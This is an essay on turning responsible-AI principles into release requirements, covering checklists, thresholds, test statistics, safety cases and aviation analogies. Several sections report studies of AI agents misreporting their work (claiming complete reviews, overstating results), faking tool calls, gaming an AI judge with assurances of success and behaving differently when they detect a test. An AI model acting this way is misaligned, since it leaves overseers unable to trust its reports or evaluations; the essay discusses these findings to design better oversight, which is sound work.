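The older studies describe an informal system. Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed fairness checklists with practitioners, but designing a checklist cannot show whether it changes what a company ships. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams usually welcomed the ethics staff but then resisted changes that would delay a launch. The ethics staff had no authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion, and some avoided the word "ethics" and talked about product quality instead. Teams often consulted them only after a model was trained, when there was little time to change it.

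This supports the premise that teams set advice aside under deadline pressure, although the sample was small and far from random. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated or free to speak. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey with a similar result, in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that were never carried out.

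A small minority of the interviewees worked under something closer to a release gate. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a product classed as a "sensitive use" then needed a committee's approval. Participants usually viewed these processes favourably. Opinions on checklists were mixed. Interviewees didn't expect a checklist to fix a product by itself, but thought it could alert an expert reviewer, who would then talk to the team. This role is more modest than the surgical checklist's, and probably more realistic.

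The ethics staff believed that product managers held the power over launches. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) reports what product managers themselves said in 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people in product management. They thought their job was to uphold standards set by senior leaders, which is what the title means by "guardrails", and did not see themselves as gatekeepers. They could review work within the team or protect personal data on their own initiative, but they needed the organisation's backing to audit a product or delay its shipment. Because the ethics staff looked to product managers for a decision and product managers looked to their leaders, a product can easily ship without anyone deciding that it should.

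Smith and colleagues found that some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely at companies with leadership commitment and organisational principles. This is some evidence that written principles matter when leaders support them. But the survey compared people in different companies at one time, and the same respondents described both their employer and their own conduct. A company that already takes responsible AI seriously may well adopt both the principles and the practices.

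The evidence for human review gates on AI-written code is no firmer. Jarmak classes it as only "directional", not strong.

### What carries over from surgery to AI releases

The clearest lesson for AI companies is that reporting a completed review for every release is weak evidence that the reviews prevent harm. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance without a detectable fall in deaths. Michigan's arrangement was better because infection-control staff independent of the intensive care units counted the infections. An AI company could likewise have people outside the product team record the incidents that follow each release.

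AI teams also need the resources to follow a checklist, which the supply cart gave clinicians in Michigan. Ali and colleagues describe teams without the money to relabel a flawed dataset or the staff time to run a fairness evaluation. If a checklist requires such work without funding it, teams will mostly give excuses for not doing it.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A hospital performs similar operations thousands of times and knows within a month whether most patients recovered. An AI developer releases far fewer systems, each different from the last, and may never learn of some harms, such as a slightly unfair loan decision. It would therefore struggle to tell from its own figures whether a gate works.

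Incentives also differ between hospitals and AI companies. A surgeon who skips a step saves a few minutes and still wants the patient to live, while a product team that skips a review may meet a launch date on which promotions depend. Voluntary checklists are therefore probably less effective in AI companies, which strengthens the case for giving reviewers the power to stop a release. But that power is also harder to use than a nurse's power to interrupt a catheter insertion. The doctor can usually correct the problem in minutes, while a team whose model is rejected may need weeks of work to fix it, so the reviewer will need much stronger backing from senior management.

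The best items on the hospital checklists name an act with a known benefit. For example, the surgical team confirms that the patient received antibiotics within the hour before the first cut, and earlier studies had shown that doing this prevents infections. In the pilot hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%. AI principles rarely name such an act. Ali and colleagues interviewed one person who had recommended fairness toolkits to engineers. The engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could give them a clear answer.

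## Rewriting a principle as a requirement that a release can fail

To give engineers a clear target, a company has to turn a principle into a requirement, which takes eight steps. The table follows these steps for an imaginary company whose AI agent reviews a folder of code before a product ships, then reports on its review. The starting principle is that the system should be honest about what it did.

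| Step | Question to answer | Answer for the review agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | What does the guidance ask for? | Honesty about what the system did |
| Harm | What goes wrong if the system falls short? | A developer ships a flaw in a file the agent never opened |
| People affected | Who bears the harm? | The developer, and customers whose data the flaw exposes |
| Required behaviour | What must the system do, or the team write? | The report matches the log and names any skipped work |
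| Measure | What can a reviewer count? | The share of test tasks in which the report contradicts the log |
| Threshold | At what value does the release fail? | Above 2% |
| Evidence | What must the team hand over? | Logs, reports and scores for the exact release candidate |
| Owner | Who produces the evidence and fixes failures? | A named engineering manager |

The team identifies the harm before choosing a measure because the harm determines what the measure has to detect. A team that skips this step will probably measure whatever is easiest to count.

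The harm in the table is realistic. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents built on twelve models by asking them to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review, then comparing each report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in everyday use.

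### Two drafts that don't work

A first draft might read, "The agent must report on its work honestly and transparently." This is too vague for a release to fail, because it doesn't specify which result would violate it.

The word "honestly" is also a problem because it usually refers to what a speaker believes. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgement at the time. Suppose the log shows a failed test and the report states that every test passed. The report is false, but Xiao and colleagues would call the verdict on honesty inconclusive without evidence of what the model had judged. A team could therefore excuse every false report as an honest mistake, which doesn't help a developer who relied on one. The requirement should be that the report matches the log, regardless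 of what the agent believed.

A second draft might read: "In at least 90% of test tasks, the report makes no false claim about which files the agent read." A reviewer can check this, but an agent can pass by not mentioning the files it skipped. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8% of its runs, so it was the only one of the twelve models that would have passed. In another 54%, it left files unopened and didn't say so. It therefore misled the user in 62% of runs overall, the same as Claude Sonnet 5 and more often than seven other models. The second draft covers only part of the harm, because a developer who doesn't know that a file went unread is in danger whether the report made a false claim about it or omitted it.

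### The finished requirement

A version that avoids both faults could read:

> The agent's report contradicts the action log in no more than 2% of a set of review tasks that the product team has not seen. A report contradicts the log if it claims an action or result that the log does not support, or does not name a part of the requested work that the agent skipped. The limit applies to all tasks together and, separately, to the tasks that the agent left unfinished.

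An agent that takes a shortcut still passes if it says so in its report. This fits the definition in *MCAIR* (2026), under which a report is unfaithful only if it claims or strongly implies more than the log supports. The agent has to name the part it skipped. Otherwise, it could pass by ending every report with "some files may not have been reviewed".

The separate limit for unfinished tasks comes from another result. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand parts of the work to helper agents, the agents were more likely to open every file. But for each of the six models in that experiment, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading. A single rate over all tasks can improve because the agent finishes more work, even if its reporting is no better.

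The requirement covers results as well as actions because of a study of ordinary coding work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. Of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, only 4% misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved. A measure that only counted opened files would miss these overstatements. For example, one agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" after sending out a fix, but the health check had tested the older version.

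The 2% is an illustration, and a company should work out what its own figure means for users. If a team runs fifty reviews a week, 2% allows about one misleading report a week. The number of test tasks needed to show that an agent meets such a limit has to be worked out statistically. All twelve models tested by Smyth and colleagues would have failed, since even the best misled the user in 36% of runs. The company could still pass without a better model by adding ordinary software that compares the folder with the log and attaches a list of unopened files to every report. This is legitimate because the software is part of the release candidate.

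Software that the agent can't alter should write the log used as evidence, because agents can fake tool calls. In the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of this, according to a METR analysis that Smyth and colleagues cite. The scoring can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues' detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims that human annotators had marked, and about 9% of its alarms were false. People should therefore check a sample of the reports it passes as well as those it flags.

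The owner is the person who has to act when the result is bad. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) similarly recommends that one person be personally responsible for each risk. Someone other than the owner should decide whether the requirement is met, just as a bank's validators should have no stake in the models they check.

### How Microsoft breaks goals into requirements

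Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for AI products, turns principles into requirements for the whole company. Microsoft (2022) published version 2 with its individual requirements, grouped under goals that belong to the company's AI principles. One fairness goal is that a system should work about equally well for different demographic groups. The team identifies the groups at risk, chooses metrics and test data, sets release criteria and then runs the evaluation. For each metric, it must document "the target maximum (absolute or relative) performance difference between groups".

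Microsoft required each team to set a numeric target but let the team choose the number. This is reasonable because a dictation tool and a medical product need different limits, but a team could pick a target it already met unless a reviewer objected. Missing a target didn't automatically stop a release. Under the goal on human oversight, for example, a team that missed its target had to consult its reviewers and document a plan for managing the gap until it could be closed.

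Microsoft has since rebuilt the standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), one chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops and another covers its use of other firms' AI applications. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service and application that Microsoft develops, with scenario requirements added for particular cases, such as frontier models, agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out which capabilities or uses need further assessment. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an internal tool directs them to the requirements that apply.

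This design spares simple products some of the work of a uniform review, but it relies on accurate answers, and Microsoft added quality checks on the process. The 2026 standard also prohibits Microsoft from deploying another firm's application for a use in a restricted category. Individual teams can add their own limits. For example, the team behind a Microsoft website assistant runs automated tests of safety and of whether answers are supported by their sources, and halts deployment if the results are too poor.

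### Starting from regulation

A company can also start from the law. In *RAI Guidelines* (2023), Constantinides and colleagues derived 22 guidelines from articles of the EU's AI Act and international technical standards, and built them into an interactive tool. They tested it with 14 researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company. Participants found that the guidelines suited their roles and that the examples helped them reflect on their choices.

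The method covers the subject well and identifies which guidelines concern each role, which helps with naming an owner. But the study tested whether people found the guidelines usable, and a usable guideline may still not define what counts as failure. A company could use such a list to find subjects it has overlooked, then apply the remaining steps, from harm to owner, to each one. Meeting the law's testing duties is a separate task.

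### Process, outcome and safeguard requirements

The review agent's requirement concerns an outcome, a rate that must stay below a limit. Requirements can also concern a process (somebody did a piece of work) or a safeguard (a control holds under attack). A careful company would probably want all three for a serious risk, because each can miss failures that the others catch.

Process requirements are the easiest to write and check. Version 2 of Microsoft's standard required teams to complete an impact assessment and get their reviewers' approval before development started. But a team can write an excellent assessment and still build a harmful product.

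Outcome requirements address the harm more directly, but only for situations like those tested. They can miss rare disasters and deliberate attacks. They are also reliable only if the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Microsoft reports research in which reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation. If agents overclaim less when they detect a test, the test will understate the problem.

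A safeguard requirement for the review agent might be that its log must stay unchanged every time testers instruct it to alter the log. This covers attacks that ordinary test tasks wouldn't include, but it can miss any the testers didn't think of. The safeguard may also work perfectly but protect against the wrong danger, since an agent with a tamper-proof log can still mislead every developer who reads only the report.

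Campos and colleagues combine the last two kinds for frontier models. A developer first states how much risk it will accept, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then sets pairs of thresholds. If the model reaches a certain score on dangerous tasks, its safeguards must reach a matching level, and development stops until they do. However, the match depends on experts' estimates of how an attack would unfold, which could be badly wrong.

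### Gaming the measure

Once a release depends on a number, people will look for the easiest way to improve it. The review agent's team could tune the agent on the test tasks, or argue for short tasks that it always finishes. A model can also learn to exploit a measure without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues describe a model, trained to simulate the output of software tools, that learned to insert assurances of success. Its scores from an AI judge rose without any improvement in accuracy. They warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector of false reports may teach it to evade the detector.

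A good result for one model can also fail to hold for later ones. OpenAI reported that training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure reduced its false claims. Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, were still misleading in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

Several precautions make gaming harder. People outside the team can keep the test tasks secret and replace them regularly. The company can forbid training on the detector that scores the release. It can also add a second requirement that the obvious trick would violate. For example, an agent that opens three files and truthfully lists the other forty as unread would pass the honesty requirement, so the company also needs a requirement for how much of the work the agent completes. After launch, the company can score a sample of real reports, because a large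 gap between those results and the test results suggests that the measure no longer works.

Teams can still game a measure, so it will probably become less effective over time and need replacing. But that is a weak reason to go back to "honestly and transparently", which a team can satisfy without any effort.

### The moral choice inside a measure

Whoever picks the measure also makes a value judgment, often without noticing. Suppose one speech recogniser is right 95% of the time for one group of speakers and 88% for another, while a second recogniser is right 85% of the time for both. A rule that allows a gap of at most five points blocks the first and passes the second, although the first works better for everyone. A rule that requires at least 87% for every group does the opposite. Both rules are reasonable readings of "fair", and no one can choose between them on statistics alone.

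Measuring one value can also lead a company to neglect another. *Trilemma* (2026) placed agents in a simulated company where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. If the gate measures only honesty, an agent that reveals a colleague's private messages in a complete and honest report will pass. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes gates with limits on carbon and water use alongside performance and legal checks. The design has not yet been validated empirically, but it shows that leaving out such limits is also a choice.

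Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should decide, through democratic processes, how much risk to the public is acceptable. They point to aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until regulators set such limits for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own limits openly and consult the public.

The objection is correct, but it applies more strongly to vague guidance. If a rule only requires fairness, the product team decides what fairness means, and others may never learn what it decided. A written measure at least gives critics something specific to dispute. The company should record who chose the measure, which alternatives they rejected and why.

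### When a written judgement is better than a number

A numerical threshold works well when there are many similar cases and people agree on what counts as a failure. The honesty requirement qualifies because people can usually tell from the log whether it was violated. Stereotyping is harder to judge because the same sentence may be insulting in one setting and harmless in another. Version 2 of Microsoft's standard set no numerical release criterion for stereotyping, but it required teams to test for it, reconsider the design and tell customers about the risks.

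Health advice can pass an accuracy test and still miss a danger to the user. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks its Copilot Health service about calf pain but doesn't mention a recent long-haul flight. An answer about strained muscles could be factually correct but miss the detail that makes the pain dangerous. Microsoft had more than 250 clinicians, as well as members of the public, assess the product before release.

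A company can still turn such a judgement into a requirement that a release can fail:

> A clinician from outside the product team reads 200 test conversations, identifies in writing the answer most likely to injure someone, and explains whether the product should still ship and why.

The release fails if the document is missing, if it doesn't identify a worst answer, or if the clinician concludes that the product shouldn't ship. Requiring a worst answer makes it hard to approve the product without reading the conversations. Another clinician might reach a different conclusion, so for a serious product, the company could have two clinicians write separate assessments and hold the release if they disagree.

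## Thresholds and the evidence behind a decision

The 2% limit on misleading reports applies to everything the review agent will do once developers start using it, but a reviewer sees only its results on a set of test tasks. If that set is small, an agent that exceeds the limit can pass by luck. For example, an agent that misleads its users in 4% of tasks has about a 13% chance of completing fifty tasks without a misleading report. A company that sets a limit therefore also has to work out how many test tasks it needs to tell whether an agent meets it.

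### How many tests a limit needs

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since a system with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than 5% of the time. For more than about thirty tests, this limit is close to 3/n.

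| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day within that limit, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Showing that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a service used a million times a day could fail nearly 1,000 times daily within that limit. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests don't establish that. Testing alone can't practically show that a disaster is extremely rare. Campos and colleagues cite the aviation limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets it would take three billion hours of test flights without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

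Checking the review agent against its 2% limit takes about 150 tasks if no misleading reports are allowed, but an agent that misleads its users in only 1% of tasks would pass that test just 22% of the time. A fairer test uses about 970 tasks and allows up to 12 misleading reports, which sets the pass mark at about 1.2%, stricter than the limit itself. An agent exactly at the 2% limit then passes about 5% of the time, and an agent at 1% passes about 80% of the time.

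The separate limit for unfinished tasks needs its own sample. If the agent leaves one task in ten unfinished, the team has to run about 1,500 tasks to get even 150 unfinished ones. The tests also have to be independent. Fifty rewordings of the same task will probably succeed or fail together, so they may provide little more evidence than one test.

### Comparing a candidate with its predecessor

Many teams would rather ask whether the new version is worse than the one already in use, but detecting a small difference between two low failure rates takes many tests. By the usual convention, a team accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (5% two-sided significance) and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). Telling a failure rate of 1.5% from one of 1.0% then takes roughly 7,700 runs of each model, while telling 15% from 10% takes about 690 of each.

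If a system is used a million times a day, a half-percentage-point increase in its failure rate means 5,000 extra failures a day. A team that runs each version 500 times is unlikely to detect a difference that small, so a report of "no significant difference" shows very little. A better rule requires the team to show that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin, so that a small test counts against the release.

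Even that rule lets quality decline gradually. If ten releases in a row were each half a percentage point worse than the last, and each within the margin, the failure rate would rise from 1% to 6%. The company therefore also needs an absolute limit on the failure rate.

### Blocking sound systems and passing bad ones

A gate can block a sound system or pass an unsound one, and adding checks or retests changes how often each error happens. If a gate has twenty independent checks and each wrongly fails a sound system 5% of the time, the system passes all twenty with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The gate therefore blocks it about 64% of the time, and engineers who see this happen will soon stop trusting its results.

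The natural response is to let the team try again, but this creates the opposite problem. If a bad system has a 5% chance of passing each test and the team can run the test ten times, the system has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. This can happen without any cheating if the team believes each failure was a fluke.

To keep the total rate of wrongful blocks near 5%, the company could set each of the twenty checks to block a sound system only 0.25% of the time. But a more lenient check also passes more bad systems, unless the team runs more tests. This is a statistical reason to have few blocking checks and give each a large sample. For retests, the company can require the team to record every attempt, explain what it changed since the last failure and use fresh test tasks.

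In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) estimated both errors for a gate their consulting firm uses on chatbots that answer questions from a company's documents. They simulated new versions that were five percentage points worse than the old one, equal to it, or five points better, with 20 to 200 test cases per version. A naive gate, which accepted any version whose score fell by no more than three points, let through 29–42% of the worse versions.

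The researchers' own gate calculates the probability that the new version is more than three points worse. It blocks the release at 80%. In the stricter of two settings, it sends the release to a human reviewer at 40%. That setting let through 22–35% of the worse versions but also held up 24–49% of the versions that hadn't changed. When human review started at 50% instead, the gate let through 30–44% of the worse versions, so it was sometimes no better than the naive gate.

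These numbers are disappointing for a careful design, mainly because the test sets are too small. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 840 cases per version, by the same formula as before. Better statistical methods can't make up for having too few cases, but a reviewer can use them to see how uncertain the result is.

### Combining results into one decision

A release usually has several scores, and the rule for combining them can matter more than any one of them. An imaginary support chatbot might score 96 for accuracy, 94 for tone, 95 for speed and 35 for protecting personal data, with a pass mark of 70.

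| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 | Ships |
| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) | 74 | Ships |
| Minimum | 35 | Blocked |
| Hard block if data protection is below 70 | Failed | Blocked |

Averaging the scores lets a good result on politeness offset leaked addresses, which is clearly wrong. Google's ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist by Breck and colleagues for an earlier generation of machine-learning systems, used the minimum instead. It had 28 tests across four areas: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team got half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score was the lowest of the four area totals, so excellent data checks couldn't make up for absent monitoring.

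Within each area, however, points were still added together, so a team could skip the test for privacy controls and still get six out of seven for data. The minimum also treats every area as equally important, so a slow chatbot can score as low as one that leaks data. Hard blocks avoid both problems because the company chooses which failures will stop a release, whatever the other results.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines a score with hard blocks. The score is the geometric mean of four ratings: the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its legal compliance, and the organisation's control over it. Hard blocks, such as a prohibited use or a critical safety failure, cap the score at 64, one point below the minimum for a release with caveats. A blocked team also sees its score before the cap, so it can tell whether its next version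 is improving.

A geometric mean can penalise a low score only slightly more than a plain average does. One healthcare agent, built on a weak model, scored 52 for behaviour and at least 92 on every other measure. Its geometric mean was 80, and its plain average was 82. It then failed a separate test, while a finance agent that also scored 80 passed.

Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the tool, tested the index on only twelve configurations, eight of which failed the separate test. The index ranked a failing configuration below a passing one in 98% of possible pairs, counting a tie as half, compared with 94% for a plain average. There were only 32 such pairs, so the gap amounts to one or two of them. The experiment also provides almost no evidence about hard blocks. The paper reports a small gain from the cap, but in its published scores the cap changed nothing, because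 every blocked configuration was already below 57. The case for hard blocks rests instead on the logical argument that some failures shouldn't be offset by high scores elsewhere.

### Missing evidence and unreliable judges

Now suppose the chatbot's team never ran the data protection test. The average of the other three scores is 95, so skipping the test raised the result from 80 to 95. Under any rule that averages only the available scores, a team can raise its result by skipping a test it would do badly on.

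Both 2026 papers guard against it. Under Bousetouane's rule, a configuration that lacks sufficient evidence on any of the four ratings is incomplete, and a cap blocks its release until the team supplies the evidence. Zeloni and colleagues give each test case one of four outcomes:

- *Not evaluable*, if the case has no results at all.
- *Block*, if it fails a metric that the company has marked as blocking or one on a fixed list of critical failures. The list includes leaked personal data, and it applies even if somebody has wrongly set that metric to "observe only".
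- *Manual review*, if it fails a less serious metric.
- *Promote*, if none of these applies.

One blocked case blocks the whole release. If any case needs manual review or some cases are not evaluable, the release goes to a person for review. If no case can be evaluated, the release is not evaluable. Missing evidence never counts as a pass. Separating bad results from missing ones also helps the team see whether they need to improve the product or fix the test.

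A rule that lets one case block a release needs accurate detectors. If a detector for personal data wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a set of 200 harmless answers has an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm. When a release isn't promoted, Zeloni and colleagues send it to a consultant, who can look at the flagged answer. Without the consultant, the company would probably end up switching the detector off.

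A result can also be present but worthless as evidence. Companies increasingly use a language model as a judge to score another model's answers. Zeloni and colleagues gave two such judges 1,200 answers from a public benchmark and asked whether the source documents supported each one. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, the cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, would score the supported one higher about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o reached 78%, but only 62% on legal contracts. Both models are old, and current judges may well do better. But the cheap judge never returned a malformed score and its explanations sounded plausible, so a reviewer would have seen no sign in its output that the scores were unreliable.

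When a judge model's scores can block a release, the researchers want them checked against at least 100 cases that two people have labelled independently. They repeat the check for each new subject area and whenever the judge model changes. If a company skips this check, the scores it applies its threshold to may be meaningless.

### When test results don't carry over to real use

The arithmetic so far depends on the tests being a fair sample of what will happen after release. If they aren't, running more of them makes the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

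A common problem is weak elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out what a model can do. Performance depends heavily on set-up. In Bousetouane's larger test, agents built on the same mid-sized model made errors in 50% of adversarial exchanges when they had weak instructions and loosely specified tools, and in 0.5% with a full set-up. The test measured errors rather than dangerous skills, but a weak set-up could also make a model look incapable of a cyberattack, and an attacker may put in more effort than the testers did.

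The number of attempts also matters. A model that completes an attack in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts, and a more than 99% chance in a hundred. A low score on a dangerous capability is therefore reassuring only if the report states which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how hard the testers tried to improve its performance.

Test cases can also differ from those in real use. Bousetouane's agents failed in 42% of exchanges overall, but the test cases were designed to make them fail, so the figure doesn't predict how often customers would see a failure. Expecting the failure rate on easy questions to hold for confused or hostile users is the opposite and more dangerous mistake.

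Records of real use describe the system as it was, which limits what they can show about a planned change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies what such logs can establish before a company changes an agent. In its main example, the agent ran commands in a sandbox, and the proposed change was a gate that refused risky commands and let the agent try something else. A log of 7,200 episodes could not show whether either of two such gates was acceptable, because the old system had never refused anything and the log therefore contained no example of what the agent does after a refusal.

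The researchers then restored the sandbox to the moment of each refusal and ran only what followed. Because the log already existed, this took half as many calls to the agent as live tests of the two gates, and it led to the same decisions. It worked because they had saved the states in advance, so a company that wants this option has to start saving them before it knows which change it will make. When the log recorded whether harm occurred but not at which step, the highest level of harm that the researchers could not rule out rose by up to 2.5 times for a gate that stops the agent outright, because nobody could tell whether the harm came before the stop.

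The hardest problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Zhao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Needham and colleagues on models' ability to tell a test from deployment, and Microsoft's 2026 report describes models that changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. In the sandbox experiments, predictions failed when the researchers announced the gate in the agent's instructions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that test results hold only for signs of oversight that were present in testing.

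Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests and recognises all of them as tests. The 0.1% limit then holds only for situations the model takes for tests, and another 30,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't change that. A reviewer could ask the team to compare obvious test tasks with tasks replayed from real use, and to use the higher failure rate. A large gap between the two rates would be a clear warning, but a small gap is weaker evidence because the model may have recognised both sets as tests.

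### What a safety case adds to a score

Someone always has to argue from the test score to how the system will behave in use, and in many reviews nobody writes that argument down. A safety case is a written version of it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to a given context, so a safety case for staff use doesn't automatically cover a public launch.

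For the review agent, the main claim would be that its reports mislead the company's developers in no more than 2% of reviews. That claim depends on four others:

1. The agent gave at most 12 misleading reports on 970 unseen tasks.
2. Those tasks resemble the reviews that developers actually ask for.
3. The agent reports as carefully in use as it does in a test.
4. The scoring catches nearly all misleading reports.

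Only the first is a test score. If each of the other three assumptions independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 73%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the 73% shouldn't go into a release rule. But writing the assumptions down lets a reviewer go straight to the weakest one, which here is probably the third.

For the most capable models, the main claim is that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for this claim into four categories. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

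Inability is the easiest argument to support with tests, provided the elicitation was good, but developers lose the ability to make it as models improve. OpenAI could not use it for cyberattacks once its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold. Developers then have to rely on control measures or trustworthiness, and the evidence for trustworthiness is especially weakened if the model can recognise tests.

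OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply safety cases earlier than release, to training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, 卜 lists three layers that a safety case must cover: training that discourages bad behaviour, containment of the model in a secure environment, and live monitoring. As part of the first layer, teams track whether the model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

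Under the guidelines, a second person also looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Ziosi and colleagues worry that safety cases leave people feeling safer than they are. These checks are a sensible response, because a team that writes its own case will naturally look for reasons to proceed.

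A safety case can also stop being valid. 卜 reports that a newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, should trigger a plan to pause every affected training run. A test score has no such trigger. If somebody discovered that the agent could edit its own log, its score would still be 12 misleading reports in 970, even though the result would be worthless.

It is unclear how much a release decision can rely on a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. For now, a reviewer can be more confident in rejecting a bad safety case than in accepting a good one. An assumption without evidence and an unanswered dissent report are both definite failures, so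 a release rule can list them as grounds for rejection.

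## What a ship-or-not checklist should contain

An unanswered dissent report stops a release only if the company decided beforehand that it would. A ship-or-not checklist puts these decisions in one document. Each item has a question, the evidence that counts as an answer, the result that blocks the release, and an owner. The team fills out a new copy for every release candidate, so the company can later see why it shipped that version.

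### Why items need classes

A company needs to sort its checklist items into those that block a release, those on which a reviewer has to write a reasoned judgement, and those that the team only records. Product developers and airlines worked out similar divisions long ago. Some items have to be able to block, or the list is just guidance again. But if every item can block, a clumsy sentence in the help text will hold back a sound product, and managers will soon get used to overriding the list.

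Companies have used the management scholar Robert Cooper's stage-gate method for over forty years. It divides product development into stages, with a "gate" before each one, where senior managers decide whether to continue the project or kill it. The managers apply two kinds of criteria. Must-meet criteria are yes-or-no questions, and a single "no" can end the project. Should-meet criteria are scored and weighed against each other. For example, a product with a small market may still be worth making if it is easy to build, but a large market can't make up for a product being illegal. *Optimizing the Stage-Gate Process* (Edgett and Cooper) describes a first gate that mixes yes-or-no questions with others scored from 0 to 10. *Winning at new products* (Cooper, 2006) lists six typical scored criteria, including market attractiveness, technical feasibility, and the balance of risk and reward.

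An AI company should be careful about copying how these gates handle doubt. In *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, Cooper and Zhao (2026) want managers to ask whether there is a good reason not to proceed. If there isn't, the project gets a "Conditional Go", and the team learns from customers and corrects its mistakes. They argue that managers predict success poorly, since only 30% of the projects companies approve for development succeed in the market.

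That makes sense when a wrong decision mainly costs the company money. A release gate also protects people outside the company, so the default for a blocking item has to be "no". Cooper and Zhao's approach is better suited to small trials that the company can reverse, where it may learn more from a few weeks of real use than from another meeting.

An airline's minimum equipment list sets out the faults an aircraft may fly with. A US regulation, *Inoperative instruments and equipment*, forbids takeoff with broken equipment unless the aircraft has an approved list and certain other conditions are met. *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how airlines should write and use these lists. Any part that affects airworthiness has to work unless the list permits otherwise. Wings and engines aren't on the list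 because no flight can do without them.

For each listed part, the airline states how many must work, the conditions for flying without the others, and a repair deadline. The standard deadlines are 3, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day the fault was found. An airline can also list items only to track them, but such a listing does not permit flying with a fault.

An AI company could adopt the same default by listing the faults it will tolerate and treating any other fault as blocking until somebody has assessed it. The rule would then cover failures that nobody foresaw.

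The FAA also requires specific conditions. It won't approve a list that only states that a part "May be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use." For broken distance-measuring equipment, it accepts the condition that the flight stays below 24,000 feet. An AI team that ships with a known fault should also write a condition that someone can check, such as "only for orders under $100", rather than "with appropriate monitoring".

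Faults can also combine. Airline staff have to consider how several broken parts affect each other, and what would happen if another part failed during the flight. A chatbot with either slow alerts or a leaky filter may be acceptable, but one with both could leak data for days before anybody noticed.

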